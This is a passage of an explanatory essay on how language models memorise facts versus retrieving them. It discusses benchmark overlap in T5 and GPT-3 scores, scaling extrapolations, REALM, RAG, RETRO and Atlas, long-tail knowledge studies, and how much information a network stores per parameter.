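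Roughly 70% of T5's right answers were to repeated questions, which it had practised in some form. These made up 32.5% of the questions, and T5 got 77.2% of them right, which contributed 25 percentage points to its total score of about 36%. It scored about 15% on the other questions.

The smallest T5 scored 25.9%, far more than GPT-2's 4.1% but slightly less than the 26.7% in the last row, the score of a program that holds no facts beyond the answers to the training questions. The smallest T5's overall score is therefore no evidence that it had learned facts from its pre-training text. It may have been right about different questions than the program was, but Lewis and colleagues did not test it.

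T5 did more than memorise its training questions. It scored 9.4% on new questions with new answers, while BART, which came much closer to only memorising, scored 0.8%. These questions are also unusually hard, because common answers such as countries and famous people tend to appear in the training set, which excludes them from this group. Popular questions are more likely to be repeated and probably easier, so T5 would have answered some of the repeated ones without having trained on them. The effect of salient span masking is even harder to attribute to memorised training questions, because it changed only what T5 learned before it saw any of them.

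The finding changes the comparison between T5 and GPT-3. GPT-3 was not trained on the 79,000 questions and was given at most 64 of them at a time, so the repeats could have raised its score only a little. Its 29.9% covers all the test questions, including the popular ones, so it can't be compared directly with T5's 15% on new ones. Still, GPT-3's lower overall score on Natural Questions is probably better evidence of facts learned from ordinary text than T5's higher one.

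### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, chose SQuAD because it had fewer repeats than the usual question sets. Only about 1% of its test questions had a match in the training set. They removed the passages that normally come with SQuAD's questions and fine-tuned BART on each set separately. BART scored between 23% and 30% on the three usual sets and 1.5% on SQuAD. On WebQuestions, 604 of its 609 correct answers were also answers in the training set.

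The drop is partly due to SQuAD itself. Its questions come with passages, and many make little sense without them. For LAMA, Petroni and colleagues had picked out just 305 questions that made sense on their own.

Wang and colleagues also tested storing a fact separately from using it. They gave BART extra training on SQuAD passages, then hid the words that answer the questions. BART had to restore each hidden answer and also get the words after it right. It restored 87.3% of the answers after training on 20 passages, 66.3% after 547 and only 3.9% after 6,020. They then fine-tuned BART on questions about passages it could mostly recite, and tested it on other questions about the same collection. With 547 passages, human judges accepted only 6.9% of its answers, although it had restored about two thirds of the hidden ones.

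Part of the trouble was that learning to answer questions disrupted the recitation, which fell from 66.3% to 2.4%. Marking passages and questions with different labels reduced the disruption. Training BART to write out the relevant passage before answering also raised the share of accepted answers from 6.9% to 11.8%. In one example, BART had trained on a passage stating that Southern California is often abbreviated "SoCal". It answered "Southern California" when asked directly for the abbreviation, but got the answer right when it wrote out the sentence first.

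This is good evidence that a network can store a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Wang and colleagues also wrote that very large-scale pre-training was "not the ultimate solution", because GPT-3 scored lower than T5 on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. That argument is weak because T5 had been trained on questions from those two collections, and around 30% of the test questions repeated training questions, according to a study that Wang and colleagues themselves cite. They had chosen BART because T5 needed too much computing power, so their own experiments are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. They repeated one experiment with GPT-2, which scored no more than 1.1% on any of the three sets of passages, and argued that GPT-3 must have the same problem because its design is similar. But GPT-3 is much larger than GPT-2, and the dispute is about the effect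 of scale.

They also suspected that GPT-3 had seen most of the TriviaQA questions and answers on the web. Brown and colleagues had checked for this by flagging every test question that shared a run of ten words with the training text, which caught 1,390 of 7,993 TriviaQA questions. GPT-3 scored 70.8% on those and 71.3% on the rest, so copied questions had not inflated its score. The check would miss a quiz question that a website had reworded, and Lewis and colleagues had shown how common rewording is. But a web page stating in different words that a hygrometer measures humidity is also the kind of text a model is supposed to learn facts from. A fairer worry is that quiz questions cover things people like to write about, so a TriviaQA score overstates how many facts of all kinds a model holds.

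### Predicting GPT-3 from GPT-2

We can estimate how much of this was predictable in February 2019 using only GPT-2's results and the size of GPT-3, though none of the three model papers includes this calculation. GPT-2's two published scores on Natural Questions were about 0.8% at 117 million parameters and 4.1% at 1.5 billion. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 113 times as many as the larger GPT-2.

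To extend a trend, one has to decide what stays constant as models grow, and there are at least three reasonable choices:

- Accuracy might rise by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in size. GPT-2's scores give 3.0 points per tenfold increase, so a model with 175 billion parameters would score about 10%.
- The odds of a right answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), might grow by the same factor each time. That factor is about 4.6, which gives 49%.
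- Accuracy itself might grow by the same factor, as in a power law. The factor is about 4.4, which gives 87%. This rule must fail eventually, because it soon predicts scores above 100%.

GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in its prompt, the setup closest to OpenAI's test of GPT-2. All three rules predict a large improvement, but each is off by about 20 points or more. They fit GPT-2's two scores equally well and differ only when extended beyond them, because scores near zero provide very little information about the shape of the curve.

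The abstract of the GPT-2 paper says that greater capacity improves performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks", which most naturally means the first rule. A reader who trusted that sentence would have predicted 10%, which was far too low. The error came mainly from changes other than size. The version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 9.7%, more than double GPT-2's score, despite being slightly smaller. OpenAI had changed the training text, the amount of training and the way the model searched for its answers, and possibly the number of examples. Applying the first rule to GPT-3's own versions at 125 million (1.7%) and 1.3 billion parameters gives 26% for the full model, which is close. The second rule gives more than 80%. The first rule therefore described the effect of size alone well on this test, at least over this range, but a forecaster in 2019 would also have had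 to foresee the improvements in training.

By February 2020 a forecaster could have used T5 as well. The next table extrapolates from the scores of the smallest and largest T5, without salient span masking, to 175 billion parameters. It uses the official TriviaQA test set, on which those two models scored 29.1% and 50.1%. All figures are percentages.

| What stays constant | Natural Questions, from GPT-2 | Natural Questions, from T5 | TriviaQA, from T5 |
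|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 37 | 65 |
| Growth in odds | 49 | 38 | 65 |
| Growth in accuracy | 87 | 38 | 74 |
| GPT-3's actual score | 29.9 | 29.9 | 71.2 |

The three rules now give nearly the same predictions, because T5's scores were well above zero and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are a much smaller step up from T5's 11 billion than from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. For TriviaQA, the real result falls within the range of the predictions. For Natural Questions, all three are too high, probably because T5 had been trained on the repeated questions and GPT-3 had not. The rules' close agreement did not guarantee accuracy, because the method of testing changed between T5 and GPT-3.

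It was much easier to foresee that scores would rise with model size than how high they would go, and some people did foresee the rise. The GPT-3 paper credits two of its authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, with predicting at the start that a giant language model would show continued gains. They based this on the loss falling smoothly as models grew, which doesn't predict a score on trivia questions. But the GPT-3 paper also quotes an April 2020 paper which argued, about a different test, that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

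Even the direction was useful only to someone who also expected a model as large as GPT-3. In February 2020 the largest language model of this kind, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion parameters, and three months later GPT-3 had ten times as many.

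## Looking facts up instead: REALM, RAG and their successors

In February 2020, the month of the closed-book T5 study, another group at Google proposed that language models should look facts up. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) accepted that models such as BERT and T5 had stored "a surprising amount of world knowledge". But a network's size limits how much it can store, so they expected that covering more facts would take "ever-larger networks", which could be "prohibitively slow or expensive" to train. They added that it is hard to tell which facts a network has stored, or where.

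Earlier models from Ahn's and Logan's groups copied names from a database. REALM reads ordinary text instead, so nobody has to build a database first.

### How REALM learns what to read

REALM has a retriever, which picks passages from Wikipedia, and a reader, which fills a blank or answers a question after reading a passage. Call the sentence with a blank *x*, the right word *y* and a passage *z*. The probability that the system gives the right word is

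p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z, x) × p(z|x),

where the sum covers every passage. Here p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever picks the passage, and p(y|z, x) is the probability that the reader gives the right word after reading it.

To calculate p(z|x), the retriever turns the sentence and each passage into vectors. It gives each passage a relevance score by taking the inner product of the passage's vector and the sentence's, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to one.

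Suppose Wikipedia had only two passages and the sentence was "Dante was born in ____". Passage A is about Dante's family in Florence, and passage B is about his tomb in Ravenna. If the sentence's vector is (1, 2), passage A's is (1, 0) and passage B's is (0, 1), then A scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and B scores 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, so at this point in training the retriever ranks the wrong passage higher.

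| | Passage A (family) | Passage B (tomb) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that the retriever picks it | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Probability of "Florence" after reading it | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Push on the score, r | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The overall probability of "Florence" is 0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.10 = 0.316.

Nobody tells REALM which passage is useful. The training algorithm only tries to make the right word more probable, and Guu and colleagues worked out how this pushes each passage's score up or down:

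r(z) = [p(y|z, x) / p(y|x) − 1] × p(z|x).

For passage A this gives (0.90 / 0.316 − 1) × 0.27 = 0.50, and for passage B it gives −0.50. If one training step changed the scores by exactly these amounts, both passages would score 1.5, the retriever would pick them equally often, and the probability of "Florence" would rise to 0.50. (Real training changes the networks that produce the vectors, and in much smaller steps.)

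The formula raises a passage's score only when the passage makes the right word more probable than the average over all passages does. If passage B also gave Dante's birthplace, and the reader then put "Florence" at 0.95, the average would be 0.94. Passage A, at 0.90, would then lose a little, even though it contains the answer. Because the retrieval probabilities add up to one, picking A more often means picking B less often, which helps only if A is the better of the two.

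Guu and colleagues split Wikipedia into just over 13 million passages, too many to read for every training sentence. REALM therefore sums over only the most probable ones, eight during pre-training and five when it answers questions. This barely changes the total if almost all the others have probabilities near zero. A search algorithm can find the passages with the highest inner products without scoring every passage, but it needs an index of passage vectors prepared in advance.

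That index goes out of date whenever training changes the retriever, so REALM runs two programs side by side. One trains the model. About once every 500 training steps, the other uses a recent copy of the retriever to recalculate all 13 million vectors and build a new index. Between refreshes, REALM uses the old index only to choose the eight passages, and calculates their probabilities with the current retriever. When the researchers refreshed the index 30 times less often, REALM's score on the development set of Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

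Several other choices kept the retriever from learning nothing or the wrong thing. If it starts out picking irrelevant passages, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever gets no useful signal. To avoid this, the researchers first trained it to match sentences with the passages they came from. During the main training, they excluded the passage that contained the sentence itself, since the reader could copy the missing word from it. They also added an empty passage for blanks that need no looking up, and mostly avoided such blanks by hiding names and dates. Roberts's group later used this technique, called salient span masking, for T5. Hiding random words, as BERT does, lowered the score to 32.3%, barely above the 31.3% of ORQA, an earlier Google system without REALM's pre-training.

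In one of the paper's examples, the retriever finds a passage that shares a fact with the sentence but not its topic. The sentence says that one can construct an equilateral triangle with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime, and the word "Fermat" is hidden. BERT gave the missing word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. After reading a passage about the number 257 and its polygon, REALM's reader gave it a probability of almost 1. Averaged over the eight passages, the probability was 0.129, so the retriever put most of its weight on passages that did not help.

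### One curve, two readings

The REALM and T5 papers have consecutive numbers on arXiv, and each cites the other. The two groups were on friendly terms. Roberts and colleagues thanked all five REALM authors for their evaluation set-up and were "excited about combining" the two approaches. Guu and colleagues first ran their own tests of T5, then replaced their results with those Roberts and colleagues got from an improved procedure.

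The two teams nevertheless drew different lessons from the same scores. Roberts and colleagues wrote that closed-book answering "scales surprisingly well with model size". Guu and colleagues wrote that a 50-fold increase in T5's size had gained "roughly 5 points in accuracy" and required significant computation. On Natural Questions, REALM scored 40.4% with 330 million parameters, while the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 34.5%.

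The 5-point figure doesn't match the REALM paper's table, in which T5 rises from 27.0% to 34.5% on Natural Questions and from 29.1% to 37.4% on WebQuestions. It may come from the group's earlier T5 tests. The error doesn't undermine the argument, because the correct gain of 7.5 points on Natural Questions is still small for a fiftyfold increase in model size.

The choice of questions matters more. On TriviaQA, the same increase in size raised T5's score from 29.1% to 50.1%, a gain of 21 points. Guu and colleagues used only questions whose writers did not already know the answer, because these better reflect what people want to find out. This sensible rule excluded TriviaQA, whose quiz writers knew the answers. Since size helped most on that dataset, someone who read only the REALM paper would have underestimated how much larger models could gain.

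The comparison also overstated the benefit of retrieval, because REALM had been trained to fill in hidden names and dates and the first T5 models had not. With the same kind of training, T5 rose to 36.6% on Natural Questions, according to the later RAG paper, closing about a third of the gap with REALM. On WebQuestions it rose to 44.7%, ahead of REALM's 40.7%.

T5's scores then changed between versions of the paper. The first version claimed that T5 "outperforms models that explicitly look up knowledge" on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, although it acknowledged that REALM did better on both. In the final version, the largest T5 without the special masking scored 32.6% on Natural Questions, down from 34.5% in the first. This was slightly below ORQA's 33.3%, so plain T5 no longer beat even the older retrieval systems. With the masking, its final WebQuestions score was 40.8%, level with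 REALM's. The gap between looking up and remembering therefore depended on the question set, the training method and the version of the paper, but retrieval stayed ahead on Natural Questions throughout.

### RAG and tasks that need a source

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., May 2020) introduced RAG, whose name later became the general term for this kind of system. Four of the researchers, Patrick Lewis, Fabio Petroni, Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel, had also worked on LAMA. The team still found it exciting that models store facts in their parameters, but objected that such models can't easily revise what they have stored, can't show where an answer came from, and sometimes make things up. Unlike the argument in the REALM paper, these objections don't depend on how much a network can hold.

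"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" called a task knowledge-intensive if one could not reasonably expect people to do it without an outside source. Natural Questions fits this definition well, since Alec Radford had got only 14 to 17 out of 100 right from memory. But the definition depends on what people can do, and a model trained on much of the web may not need a source for the same tasks. GPT-3 appeared in the same month as the paper and answered 71% of TriviaQA's questions without one.

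RAG joins a retriever to BART, which writes its answer word by word instead of copying it from a passage. The retriever again compares vectors by inner product, now over 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. It had already been trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, so the researchers could leave the passage vectors fixed and train only BART and the part of the retriever that reads the question. This meant they didn't have to keep recomputing the passage vectors during training, as REALM did.

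RAG came in two versions, which combine the retrieved passages differently. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer from each passage and then averages the results. RAG-Token averages across the passages separately for each word. Suppose the retriever gives two passages equal weight and the answer has two words. One passage makes the first word 80% probable and the second 20%, and the other passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. RAG-Token should therefore do better when an answer combines facts from different passages, and it did do better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts. RAG-Sequence was slightly ahead on Natural Questions.

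One clue, about Hemingway, shows RAG-Token combining retrieved knowledge with knowledge stored in its parameters. As the model began the title *A Farewell to Arms*, it put most weight on the passage that mentioned that novel. After the first word of the title, the weights evened out across the passages, which suggests that BART no longer needed that passage. Given only the words "The Sun", BART without retrieval completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. The retrieved passages seem to have prompted BART to produce titles it had already stored. RAG also correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

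RAG scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, four points more than REALM. The next table compares RAG with T5, using the T5 scores quoted in the RAG paper, and shows how large T5 would have to be to match RAG if each tenfold increase in size kept adding the same number of points.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| RAG | 44.5% | 68.0% |
| T5's gain per tenfold increase in size | 4.4 points | 12.3 points |
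| Size at which T5 would match RAG | about 2 trillion | about 320 billion |

These figures are rough, but the contrast they show is accurate. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, matched RAG on TriviaQA but scored far below it on Natural Questions.

In the RAG paper, Lewis and colleagues tested how the model handled facts that change. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked RAG who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the Wikipedia and the leaders came from different years, it scored 4% to 12%. Ahn's group had argued in 2016 that a model can't keep its facts current in its parameters. With RAG, replacing the text was enough to update the answers, without changing the parameters.

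### RETRO and Atlas

REALM and RAG searched only Wikipedia and mainly answered questions. In December 2021, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues extended retrieval to general text prediction in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. They reasoned that adding parameters helps a model both by letting it do more computation and by letting it memorise more, and they wanted to separate the two effects. Their model, RETRO, divides text into chunks of 64 tokens (words or word pieces). Before predicting a chunk, it searches a database of about 1.75 trillion tokens for passages similar to the previous chunk. It then reads the passages it finds, along with the text that followed them in the original documents.

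Retrieval helped models of every size tested, from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, by about as much as multiplying the number of parameters by ten. But some of the gain came from copying. On one Wikipedia test, perplexity fell from 21.5 without retrieval to 18.5 when RETRO searched Wikipedia and to 3.2 when it searched the full database. The researchers attribute the 3.2 partly to near-copies of the test articles that their filter missed. Copying doesn't explain all of the gain, because RETRO still beat the ordinary models at every size on Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily changed after the database was complete. On mathematics problems, it did no better than a model without retrieval.

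The fairest comparison of remembering with looking up comes from Borgeaud and colleagues, who tested two models of nearly the same size from the same laboratory on Natural Questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.4% from memory, and RETRO scored 45.5% with retrieved passages. Fusion-in-Decoder, which is built on T5 and also reads retrieved passages, scored 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO relied too little on the text it retrieved.

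In August 2022, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues asked in *Atlas* whether a model needs to memorize many facts to learn a task from a few examples. Their model, also called Atlas, has 11 billion parameters and reads 20 retrieved passages per question. After fine-tuning on 64 questions, it scored 42.4% on Natural Questions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 39.6% from memory with 64 examples in its prompt. Atlas scored 60.4% when fine-tuned on all the training questions, and 64.0% when it also retrieved passages from a version of Wikipedia from the same period as the questions.

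Atlas did much worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to moral scenarios. With five examples per subject it scored 47.9%, a little above GPT-3's 43.9% but far below the 67.5% of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and no retrieval. Retrieval did help, as Atlas got 43.4% under simpler scoring, compared with 36.1% for a T5 model of the same size without retrieval. But the gain was too small to make up for Chinchilla's advantage in training, which used about 14 times as much computation. Many exam questions require the model to work something out, even when a retrieved passage states the relevant facts.

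### Was memorising facts too expensive?

The REALM group's worry about cost was justified if we count parameters per fact. REALM scored 40.4% on Natural Questions with 330 million parameters. In Izacard and colleagues' comparison, the first model to come close without looking facts up was PaLM, about 1,600 times larger. The true ratio is probably smaller, because REALM had trained on 79,000 questions, including rewordings of many test questions, while PaLM was given 64. Extending T5's trend suggests that T5 would have needed about 250 billion parameters to match REALM, about 750 times as many as REALM had.

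A figure such as "25 times fewer parameters" exaggerates the saving, though, because it leaves out the storage needed for the text. RETRO's index takes up 93 terabytes, hundreds of times more than GPT-3, which takes up about 0.35 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Retrieval may still be cheaper, because disk space costs much less than the memory of the chips that run a model, and updating a database doesn't require retraining.

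Guu and colleagues did not foresee that companies would pay for ever-larger networks anyway. GPT-3 arrived three months after REALM. Nobody trains a model with hundreds of billions of parameters just to answer trivia questions, and the MMLU results show one reason to want such a model even when it can look facts up. Once a company has paid for the model, the facts it learned during training add almost nothing to the cost.

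Roberts and colleagues were right that stored knowledge would keep growing with model size, and their TriviaQA curve was a better guide to GPT-3's performance than anything in the REALM paper. They were wrong, or at least too early, to present T5 as a match for systems that look facts up. The later study of repeated questions found that T5 fell much further behind Fusion-in-Decoder on questions that did not repeat ones in its training data.

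### Trade-offs measured in 2026

The early comparisons set finished systems against each other, and these differed in training text, design and fine-tuning. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, controlled for these differences. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them databases of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. On nine sets of questions, they measured the loss on the right answer and fitted the formula

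loss = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR),

leaving out some constants that only set the units. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the database. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, and the rest is what retrieval takes off it. For Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so with the same database and the same training per parameter, a model ten times larger gets only a quarter of the reduction (10^(−0.6) ≈ 0.25). Larger models presumably know more of the answers already.

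The formula's predictions had an average error of 6.3% for combinations of model and training that the researchers had held back, and an error of 11% for held-back model sizes. It's a much better basis for forecasting than anyone had in 2020, although it shouldn't be trusted far beyond 3 billion parameters.

Singh and colleagues found that a small database, with one token per model parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed. This seems to conflict with RETRO, which kept improving as its database grew to trillions of tokens. Part of the explanation may be that RETRO was tested on predicting web text, where a larger database is more likely to contain a near-copy of the text, while Singh and colleagues tested answers to questions.

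They also compared retrieving from new text with retrieving from text the model had already trained on. For their larger models, the training text gave 72–92% of the gain that new text gave, so retrieval is useful even for text a model has trained on. If training had left these facts in a usable form, looking them up again should have helped much less. Training on a document evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use its contents later. Wang's group had already seen this with BART, which could recite passages but not answer questions about them.

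Accuracy followed a different pattern from loss. On the multiple-choice tests, larger and better-trained models generally gained more correct answers from retrieval, although the probability of the right answer rose more for small models. Retrieved text can also make wrong options more probable, and a stronger model may be better at telling them from the right one. Whether retrieval matters less as models grow therefore depends on the measure used.

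### Models with few facts, and models that search

If a model can look everything up, researchers might try to keep facts out of its parameters. *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the 2026 study that replaced names in the training text with markers, tested this approach. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way scored 3.7% on LAMA's questions from memory, compared with 33.8% for an otherwise identical model trained on normal text. But when a keyword search supplied Wikipedia passages, models trained on text with markers scored 44.9% on Natural Questions and 63.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 35.7% and 52.8% for the ordinary models.

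This is probably because a model that has no memorized facts to rely on has to use the passage. But the researchers also replaced the names in the questions and passages with markers, and put the real names back into the answers afterwards. That would be awkward in a conversation, where knowing who Dante was helps in understanding the question. The models were small, so the study doesn't show what a large model would lose if it were trained this way.

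Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train on text with all its names, and they can also query a search engine and read the results before answering. Unlike REALM and RAG, which searched every time, they have to choose when to search. The 2026 study tested this choice on a small scale. On Natural Questions, the ordinary model searched 41% of the time and gave unsupported answers 21.5% of the time. The model trained without names searched 56% of the time and gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time. That search rate is still low for a model that can recall almost nothing, so it seems that a model has to learn separately to recognise when it lacks a fact.

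A model that searches may find text that contradicts what it has stored. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied this in Atlas, using only questions it could also answer from memory. When they gave it a sentence stating that Milan became the capital of Sweden in 1634 and asked for Sweden's capital, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. When the sentence stated that Milan became the capital of Italy, it answered "Stockholm". In general, Atlas relied more on the text than on its memory when the text looked relevant. This helps when a fact has changed, such as who is president, but it also makes the answers depend on the text being accurate. Atlas's test of relevance was also crude. When the sentence stated only that Milan became well known in Sweden, it still answered "Milan"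 with a probability of 0.98.

Searching also takes time, and someone has to maintain the index. To avoid both, Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, tried to turn looked-up facts back into parameters. They attached an extra network with 1.5 billion parameters to a model with 7 billion, which they left unchanged. They gave the model Wikipedia text along with related passages and saved its predictions, then trained the extra network to nudge the model towards the same predictions without the passages. After they trained it on all of English Wikipedia, the exact-match score across five sets of questions rose from 25.9% to 26.7%.

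## Which facts models learn, and which they can recall

In 2016 Ahn and colleagues doubted that a language model could learn much about people whose names appear only a few times in its training text. Testing this on a large model requires access to its training text, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-3. By 2022 other developers had released large models with their training text, and two groups measured how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how much people write about that fact. By 2026 another group had combined frequency and model size in a single formula.

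### Counting the documents about Dante

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of questions and counted the training documents that could have taught a model each answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find such documents, they used a program to link the names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

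A document can mention both Dante and Florence without giving Dante's birthplace. When the researchers read 300 of the documents their program picked out for TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Size also mattered, since on questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM was right more than four times as often as its 560-million-parameter version.

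People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the shorter training may explain part of the fall. The experiment is still much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation alone.

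### PopQA and the least popular questions

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that was easier to obtain, the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. They turned about 14,000 Wikidata facts of 16 kinds into a set of questions called PopQA. Page views are available for any subject, so the researchers could include GPT-3 without seeing its training text.

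GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right, and the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model, got 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions the scores were much closer, with GPT-3 at 19%, the same GPT-Neo at 16% and a 6-billion-parameter version at 15%. Even these low scores probably include some correct guesses. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly varied with popularity. The researchers suspected that the models were using clues in the names, as BERT had done with actors whose names sounded French.

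Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that was given one Wikipedia passage per question beat GPT-3 working from memory. When GPT-3 was given retrieved passages, 17% of its answers changed from wrong to right, but 10% changed from right to wrong. The retrieved passage contained the answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and only 14% of those where it did harm. Mallen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 use retrieval only for questions about less popular subjects and write its own background passage for the others. This raised its score to 46.5%, which was 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike.

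### Two forecasts about rare facts

Both groups wrote down what they expected from larger models. Mallen and colleagues expected larger models to know less popular subjects reliably, but they did not expect the popularity threshold to move "far into the long tail" at practical sizes.

Kandpal and colleagues gave a number. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Extending the line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong retrieval system. That is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM. (The introduction to the same paper gives 10¹⁵.)

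A small, steady gain from each tenfold increase in size can look like a strong trend on a graph and still be too slow to be of practical use. This could explain why the two groups seem to disagree about whether size helps with rare facts at all, even though Kandpal's group called it highly beneficial. The estimate of 10¹⁸ assumes developers will keep training models as BLOOM's developers did, but improvements in training had already made the straight-line forecast from GPT-2 to GPT-3 far too low.

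### How a network stores a fact

GPT-3, BLOOM and nearly all later language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters, work like a memory. Leaving out some constants, each one computes

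FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

Here *x* is the vector representing the text so far, and *K* and *V* are tables of parameters. Each row of *K*, called a key, has a matching row of *V*, called a value. The layer scores each key by taking its inner product with *x*, much as REALM's retriever scores passages. The function *f* replaces negative scores with zero. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's score and adds up the results.

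If the text is "Dante was born in", one key might respond to sentences about birthplaces, with a value that raises the probability of all city names. Another might respond to Dante, with a value that raises the probability of words connected with him, such as "Florence", "Beatrice" and "Inferno". "Florence" is the only word that both values make more probable, so it becomes the most probable next word.

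Geva's group examined a model with 16 feed-forward layers, each with 4,096 pairs of keys and values. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages to which each responded most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly about wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more often about topics, such as television shows. The group also checked whether the word to which a value gave the highest probability was the next word in its key's top passage. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but thousands of times the rate expected by chance.

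A typical text activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single pair. A fact such as Dante's birthplace is therefore not stored in a single row of the network. Facts can also be stored outside the feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed these layers entirely from small models and found that the remaining network stored just as much per parameter, as long as it was trained on each fact 1,000 times. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity per parameter fell by more than a third.

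### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li mainly wanted to know how much information a network can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and gender. A birthplace chosen from 200 cities carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and all six attributes together carry 47.6 bits. After training a model on biographies of these people, they used its loss on the names and attributes to calculate how many bits it must have stored. The calculation uses the same entropy argument as for the population born in Rome, Florence and Naples.

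When trained on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes, and never more than 2.3. When trained on each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a network the size of BERT-large could hold 680 million bits, enough for the facts about roughly 14 million of these people, excluding their names. LAMA's two encyclopaedic sets contain about 40,000 facts, so BERT-large probably failed on most of them for reasons other than a lack of capacity.

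Much real training text contains few facts worth storing, and training on it reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and showed each useful fact 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. They then put a marker at the start of each useful text, like adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia article. With the marker, the models stored half as much as they did without the junk, although the researchers never told them what the marker meant.

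In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of 64 symbols. Each symbol had 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per string. No part of a random string helps to predict another, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising. As they added strings, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

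The figures differ partly because the experiments count different things. Models trained on biographies also have to learn how English sentences work, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not count that learning. Morris and colleagues counted every bit, and their models had no language to learn. Their models could also be trained for much longer, and a set of 36,000 strings would have passed through the model about 57,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes an adaptation of their method in which models memorised random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

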